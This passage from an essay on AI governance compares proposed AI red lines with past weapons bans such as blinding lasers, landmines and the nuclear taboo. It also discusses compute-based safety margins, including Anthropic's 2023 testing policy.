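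McGill University's *AI red lines* (2026) describes how Anthropic refused to give the American military unrestricted use of its models, ruling out mass surveillance of citizens and fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The company lost its contract. According to War on the Rocks, the Defense Department then designated it a "supply chain risk," which courts have deemed unlawful. A company can keep firm limits even when it loses business, but its refusal does not bind its competitors, and it gives a foreign army no reason to expect restraint.

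### Prohibitions without a natural boundary

The ban on blinding lasers is the best evidence that a simple prohibition can hold without a natural boundary or an event like Hiroshima. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Laser power varies continuously, and armies may still use weaker "dazzlers" that blind people temporarily. The ban distinguishes lasers by their purpose instead of their power. Scharre and Lamberth judge that it has worked remarkably well so far.

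They also found that complete bans have generally lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The treaties on land mines and cluster munitions have a simple rule, never to use these weapons, and deal with the complications in the definitions. This suggests that negotiators could handle the hard cases of AI in the definitions and still give the public a rule it can remember.

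Blinding lasers were easy to ban in one respect, because armies gave up little. Purpose is also a less useful test for AI. An inspector can examine the features of a laser designed to blind, but a model that finds software flaws for a company to fix can find the same flaws for an attacker. Technical definitions can leave gaps. In 1899 governments banned shells whose sole purpose was to spread poison gas, and in 1915 the German army released gas from cylinders instead.

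The researchers in the interview study disagreed about red lines for AI systems that conduct AI research. One called such a line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy," because it allows no clever excuses. Another thought that making a line more concrete weakened its connection to the danger that prompted it. For example, a ban on models that can do a particular programming task would be easy to enforce, but it might allow dangerous models and prohibit harmless ones.

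The rule against using nuclear weapons largely avoided this tradeoff. "No nuclear explosions in war" is concrete and prevents the disaster people fear. It forbids a few uses that would do little harm, such as a depth charge far out at sea, but governments have been willing to give those up. A similarly broad rule for AI might forbid a great deal that people want. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* is among the critiques that reject the nuclear model for a general-purpose technology. *Smokey this is not nam or already over the red line*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that uneven progress adds to the difficulty, because when gains come from many small improvements, no single one stands out as the place to stop.

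### A margin around the line

A numerical limit can also protect a categorical one without replacing it, as the 5-kiloton ban did for the firebreak. The law would forbid an act, such as self-replication without approval, and a separate numerical rule would require developers to stop and add safeguards well before a model could perform that act. The number could be somewhat arbitrary, because a model slightly above it would still be far from able to perform the forbidden act.

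Anthropic's 2023 policy included a margin of this kind. The company planned to test its models each time their "effective compute," which adjusts for more efficient training, had risen fourfold. It aimed for the tests to trigger a warning when a model had a sixth of the effective compute it would need to become dangerous. This adjustment kept the margin from shrinking as training methods improved.

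How long the margin lasts depends on how fast the field moves. If developers use four to five times as much compute each year, roughly the trend of the preceding decade, and efficiency improves threefold, effective compute grows 12 to 15 times a year. A sixfold margin then lasts about eight or nine months. If efficiency improves sixfold, the margin lasts six or seven months. These estimates assume that developers know how a model's dangerous abilities grow with compute. An ability that appears suddenly, or that a user adds later by connecting the model to new tools, could use up the margin at once.

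A margin also needs someone who can measure it and enforce it on developers. The 5-kiloton ban met this condition because it applied only to the government's own laboratories. An American agency with access to companies' test results could do something similar, as could a Chinese one, but neither could easily check the other's figures. This is a reason to begin with national rules, as LaRoche and Panda (2026) recommend in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*. They argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building an international framework.
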